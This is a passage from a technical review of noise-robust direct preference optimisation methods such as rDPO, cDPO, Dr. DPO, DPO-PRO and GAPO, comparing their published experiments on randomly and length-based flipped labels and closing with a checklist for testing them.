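Chowdhury and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiment by computing the labels from a known reward. They took a GPT-2 large model fine-tuned on film reviews, gave it the first 20 tokens of a review and sampled four continuations, which make six pairs. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and the more positive one in each pair was labelled as preferred. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, used 10,000 of them for training and flipped each label with probability 0.4. The table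 gives the mean score of the reviews that each trained model wrote.

| Method | After 200 steps | After 400 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The published standard deviations measure the spread across reviews, not across training runs. DPO's final standard deviation of 0.32 is about what a mean of 0.88 would give if every review scored either 0 or 1, which would make roughly one review in eight negative. DPO dipped to 0.72 and later recovered, which shows how much a single run can vary, so the small differences lower down the table are unreliable.

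The threshold on scores explains much of the ranking. Before the flips the better review always wins, so its true win probability is 1 in every pair, while its recorded one is 0.6. With many labels and the same β for all methods, the fitted margins would be infinite for rDPO, 1 for SLiC, 0.41 for DPO, 0.10 for IPO and 0.08 for cDPO. The final scores follow this order, except that cDPO finishes 0.01 ahead of IPO.

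The test is easier than it looks because its preferences are all equally strong, so DPO's uneven shrinkage, which no choice of β can repair, does not arise. A smaller β would have moved all the uncorrected methods further in the right direction, so a fairer comparison would tune β separately for each of them.

The setup also departs from the assumptions of the rDPO theorems. The labels before flipping were not drawn from a Bradley-Terry model, and they do not show how much better the winner was. Pairs from the same prompt share answers, so they are not independent. The policy was a neural network, for which the proved error bound does not shrink to zero. The experiment ran IPO and SLiC without correction, so it does not test the corrected versions of those losses. It supports the rDPO loss under random flips but does not check the rate in the bound.

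Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the test with reward models and PPO. Plain PPO reached a mean score of 0.78, cPPO with label smoothing 0.87 and the corrected rPPO 0.94, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. They describe these results as similar to those for DPO, although smoothing had hurt DPO. PPO trains the model to produce answers with a high fitted reward, so random errors in the reward model may harm it more, and smoothing reduces those errors.

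They added no flips to Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, whose error rate is unknown. They trained rDPO with ε at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept 0.1, which ranked the test pairs best. Judge models then compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's preferred ones. The paper gives the percentage improvement in win rate over the fine-tuned starting model instead of the win rates themselves:

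| Method | GPT-2 large, judged by Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-7B, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2 | 45.8 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.3 | 39.2 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3 | 51.2 |

rDPO had four attempts at its extra setting, and the selection used test data. As with any search over ε at a fixed β, part of the gain may come from a β that was too high for plain DPO.

### rDPO as a baseline in later work

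In the appendix to their unified analysis, Zhou and colleagues compared rDPO with DPO on GPT-2 large, using the synthetic financial decisions described earlier. Randomised response flipped the labels, so rDPO had the exact rate. These are win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, with standard deviations over five seeds:

| Privacy parameter | Flip rate | DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 60.4 ± 3.0 | 65.8 ± 5.6 |
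| 0.1 | 47.5% | 55.4 ± 1.1 | 59.0 ± 4.7 |

rDPO is ahead in both rows, but each difference is less than twice its standard error if the seeds are independent. The test set has only about 170 prompts, which adds its own uncertainty.

Two features of the experiment help explain how either method learned anything at 47.5% noise, where the factor (1 − 2ε)² makes the roughly 1,440 training labels worth about four clean ones. The low-risk answer wins every pair in this dataset, so the policy has only one simple rule to learn. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned the starting model on the correct "chosen" answers before flipping any labels, so the model had already learned from the clean labels.

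They also report, without figures, that rDPO with deliberately flipped labels did better than DPO when no privacy was needed. They compare this to label smoothing and suggest that the noise may limit over-optimisation. Averaged over the flips, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels, so any real benefit would have to come from the randomness of the flips. They plan to test this on a larger dataset.

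*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a more demanding baseline, comparing Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on UltraFeedback with a share of the labels flipped against the same model trained by DPO on clean labels. A 50% win rate would therefore mean full recovery. With ε set to the true share of flipped labels, rDPO won 26.8% to 34.1% of comparisons in one set of runs and 40.0% to 49.4% in another. cDPO scored lower throughout, winning 25.7% to 32.7% in the first set and 29.9% to 43.9% in the second. Even with the right ε, rDPO usually fell short of training on clean labels, as the theory predicts, because the correction removes the bias but leaves the extra variance.

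*CompassDPO* (2026) trains on 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF with up to 30% of the labels flipped. cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline in performance but still did noticeably worse at the higher flip rates. The strongest existing method was Dr. DPO, which does not need the flip rate as an input. In the SymPO experiments, rDPO scored about the same as DPO, but the rDPO formula there may have been misprinted or wrong.

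### Distributionally robust methods

Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the average loss under the worst distribution within some distance of the data. Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures that distance by KL divergence. If l is the DPO loss on a pair and β′ is an additional setting, its loss on a batch is

−β′ log[average of exp(−l/β′)].

Dr. DPO gives high-loss pairs less weight, whereas a true worst case would give them more. At β′ = 1, exp(−l) equals σ(z), so minimising the loss over a whole dataset means maximising the average σ(z), which is the same as training with SymPO's sigmoid loss. Dr. DPO tolerates random flips at this setting because it has the same minimiser as a symmetric loss.

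Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose DPO-PRO, which keeps the prompts and answers fixed and lets an adversary change only the preference probabilities. Each pair needs an estimate q of the probability that the first answer wins, for example from several votes or a judge model. The adversary then picks the worst probability p̂ that satisfies

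(p̂ − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q).

The solution moves q by √[ρq(1 − q)] against the policy's current preference, stopping at 0 or 1, so it takes almost no computation. For the earlier example pair with q = 0.82, setting ρ = 0.03 lowers the target to 0.75 and the fitted margin from 1.52 under plain DPO to 1.12. DPO-PRO therefore adds to the shrinkage, as cDPO does. At ρ = 0.1, every pair with q between 0.35 and 0.65 has a fitted margin of zero.

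With one label per pair, q is 0 or 1 and the adversary cannot change it, so DPO-PRO is the same as plain DPO unless one smooths the labels first, as Kim and colleagues suggest. DPO-PRO guards against overconfidence on uncertain pairs more than it corrects for wrong labels.

For their main test, Kim and colleagues took a reward model's preferences on UltraFeedback as the truth and mixed each probability with its reverse, which is what random flips do on average. They trained the small Phi-3-mini model and compared its answers with the dataset's chosen ones. The win rates below are in per cent, first by reward model and then by GPT-4o-mini as judge:

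| Method | Reward model, ε = 0 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini, ε = 0 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

When the reward model is the judge, Kim and colleagues' results at ε = 0.3 put Dr. DPO first and plain DPO second. This contradicts their claim that DPO-PRO beats the other methods at every noise level with this judge.

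DPO-PRO leads at ε = 0.6, but a flip rate above one half reverses every preference, so a method that doesn't know this can do no better than learn nothing. All the values of q at this rate lie between 0.4 and 0.6. At ρ = 0.1 the fitted margin is zero on every pair, and the loss is lowest at the starting model. A score for that model would have shown whether DPO-PRO improved on it.

The noise in this test also differs from flipped labels, because mixing the probabilities adds no randomness. Anyone who knew ε could recover each true probability exactly from q. The comparison leaves out rDPO, which uses a known ε.

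Kim and colleagues ran a second test in which Llama 3 8B writes reward functions that decide which mothers in a health programme receive calls. Without noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. At ε = 0.3, the figures were 45.0%, 54.8% and 63.9%. Robustness cannot explain why Dr. DPO and DPO-PRO did so much better with noisier data, so chance probably accounts for a good part of these differences.

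### Flips that depend on answer length

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, test the GAPO method with both random and structured noise. For each batch of pairs, GAPO temporarily moves the model's parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the average margin fastest. It then measures how far each pair's margin falls and gives less weight to pairs with a large fall. The idea is that a wrong label conflicts with what the model learns from other pairs, so its margin should fall further. The paper's propositions describe this fall for small movements and do not bound the error of the trained policy.

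They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues. In the structured version they flipped labels according to length, so that the data increasingly favoured shorter answers. These are the percentages of test pairs that each method ranked correctly:

| Share flipped | Random: DPO | Random: Dr. DPO | Random: GAPO | By length: DPO | By length: Dr. DPO | By length: GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
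| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

GAPO and Dr. DPO perform almost equally well when labels are flipped at random. Flipping labels by length does far more damage, and at flip rates of 20% and above Dr. DPO does worse than both plain DPO and chance. This is probably because, once the policy has learned that shorter answers win, the correct labels that favour longer answers have the highest losses, so Dr. DPO gives them less weight. GAPO does better than Dr. DPO but only ties with DPO at 40%.

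Mistral-7B was also trained on UltraFeedback with 20% of the preference labels flipped at random. GAPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was then 27.8%, compared with 27.4% for Dr. DPO and 25.1% for SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. Without flips, GAPO had scored 35.7% and SimPO 32.1%, so noise narrowed GAPO's lead over SimPO from 3.6 points to 2.7. GAPO's 0.4-point lead over Dr. DPO is hard to interpret, because the standard deviation over three other training seeds without flips was 0.7 points for GAPO and 1.4 for SimPO.

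GAPO detects flips only weakly. After the first pass through data with 20% flips, flipped pairs weighed 16.9% less than clean pairs on average, which lowers their share of the total weight from 20% to about 17%. Each training step also takes roughly twice as long as with SimPO.

Cho, Kim and Kim do not compare GAPO with rDPO. Their results on clean data include "R-DPO", a different method that corrects for answer length, and they describe rDPO as label smoothing, although rDPO reverses label smoothing. FA-DPO's tests, described earlier, also used structured noise, but its own flip model could detect that kind of noise.

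### Checking the software

A test of rDPO is invalid if the program runs a different loss. In TRL this mistake is easy to make, because the "label_smoothing" setting gives cDPO or rDPO depending on the loss type. Zhou and colleagues ran rDPO by choosing the "robust" loss type and setting "label_smoothing" to the flip rate implied by their privacy parameter.

The first loss value in the training log cannot reveal the mistake. Every margin starts at zero, where DPO, cDPO and rDPO all have a loss of 0.69. A better check is to compute the loss on one pair with a margin of 2 and ε = 0.1:

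| Loss | Value at z = 2, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.13 |
| cDPO | 0.33 |
| rDPO | −0.12 |
| rDPO without the division by 1 − 2ε | −0.10 |

At ε = 0.4, leaving out the division makes every gradient five times smaller, so with an optimiser that does not rescale gradients, the learning rate would have to be five times higher to compensate.

### A checklist

For someone running such a test, or judging a published one, these points matter most:

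- Include several flip rates below one half, and include zero. A method that already leads at zero, as GAPO does, may simply be better suited to the data or the settings.
- Draw the clean labels from a choice model with both close and clear pairs, at least in one experiment. One can then compare the fitted margins with the true reward differences, which a win rate does not measure.
- Flip each label once, before any training. Drawing new flips on every pass would let the model see both versions of a label and average out the noise. If supervised fine-tuning uses the preferred answers, it should use the flipped labels too.
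- Add structured noise, such as flips by length, by the model that wrote the answer or on close pairs only. Random flips are the one case that rDPO is designed for.
- Give the corrected loss a wrong ε on purpose. With 20% flips, one could train at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.3, a pair with a true win probability of 0.9 has no finite best margin, so this run should show whether the method fails gently.
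- Tune β and the learning rate for every method, with the same number of attempts and on data kept apart from the final test.
- Record the margins of flipped and unflipped pairs separately, which is possible because the experimenter knows which labels are wrong. If margins keep growing in favour of the wrong answers on flipped pairs, the model is memorising the noise, however good the training loss looks.
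- Repeat the whole training run with different seeds. With a standard deviation of five points, as in some of the GPT-2 results, five seeds per method still leave a standard error of about three points on the difference between two methods.
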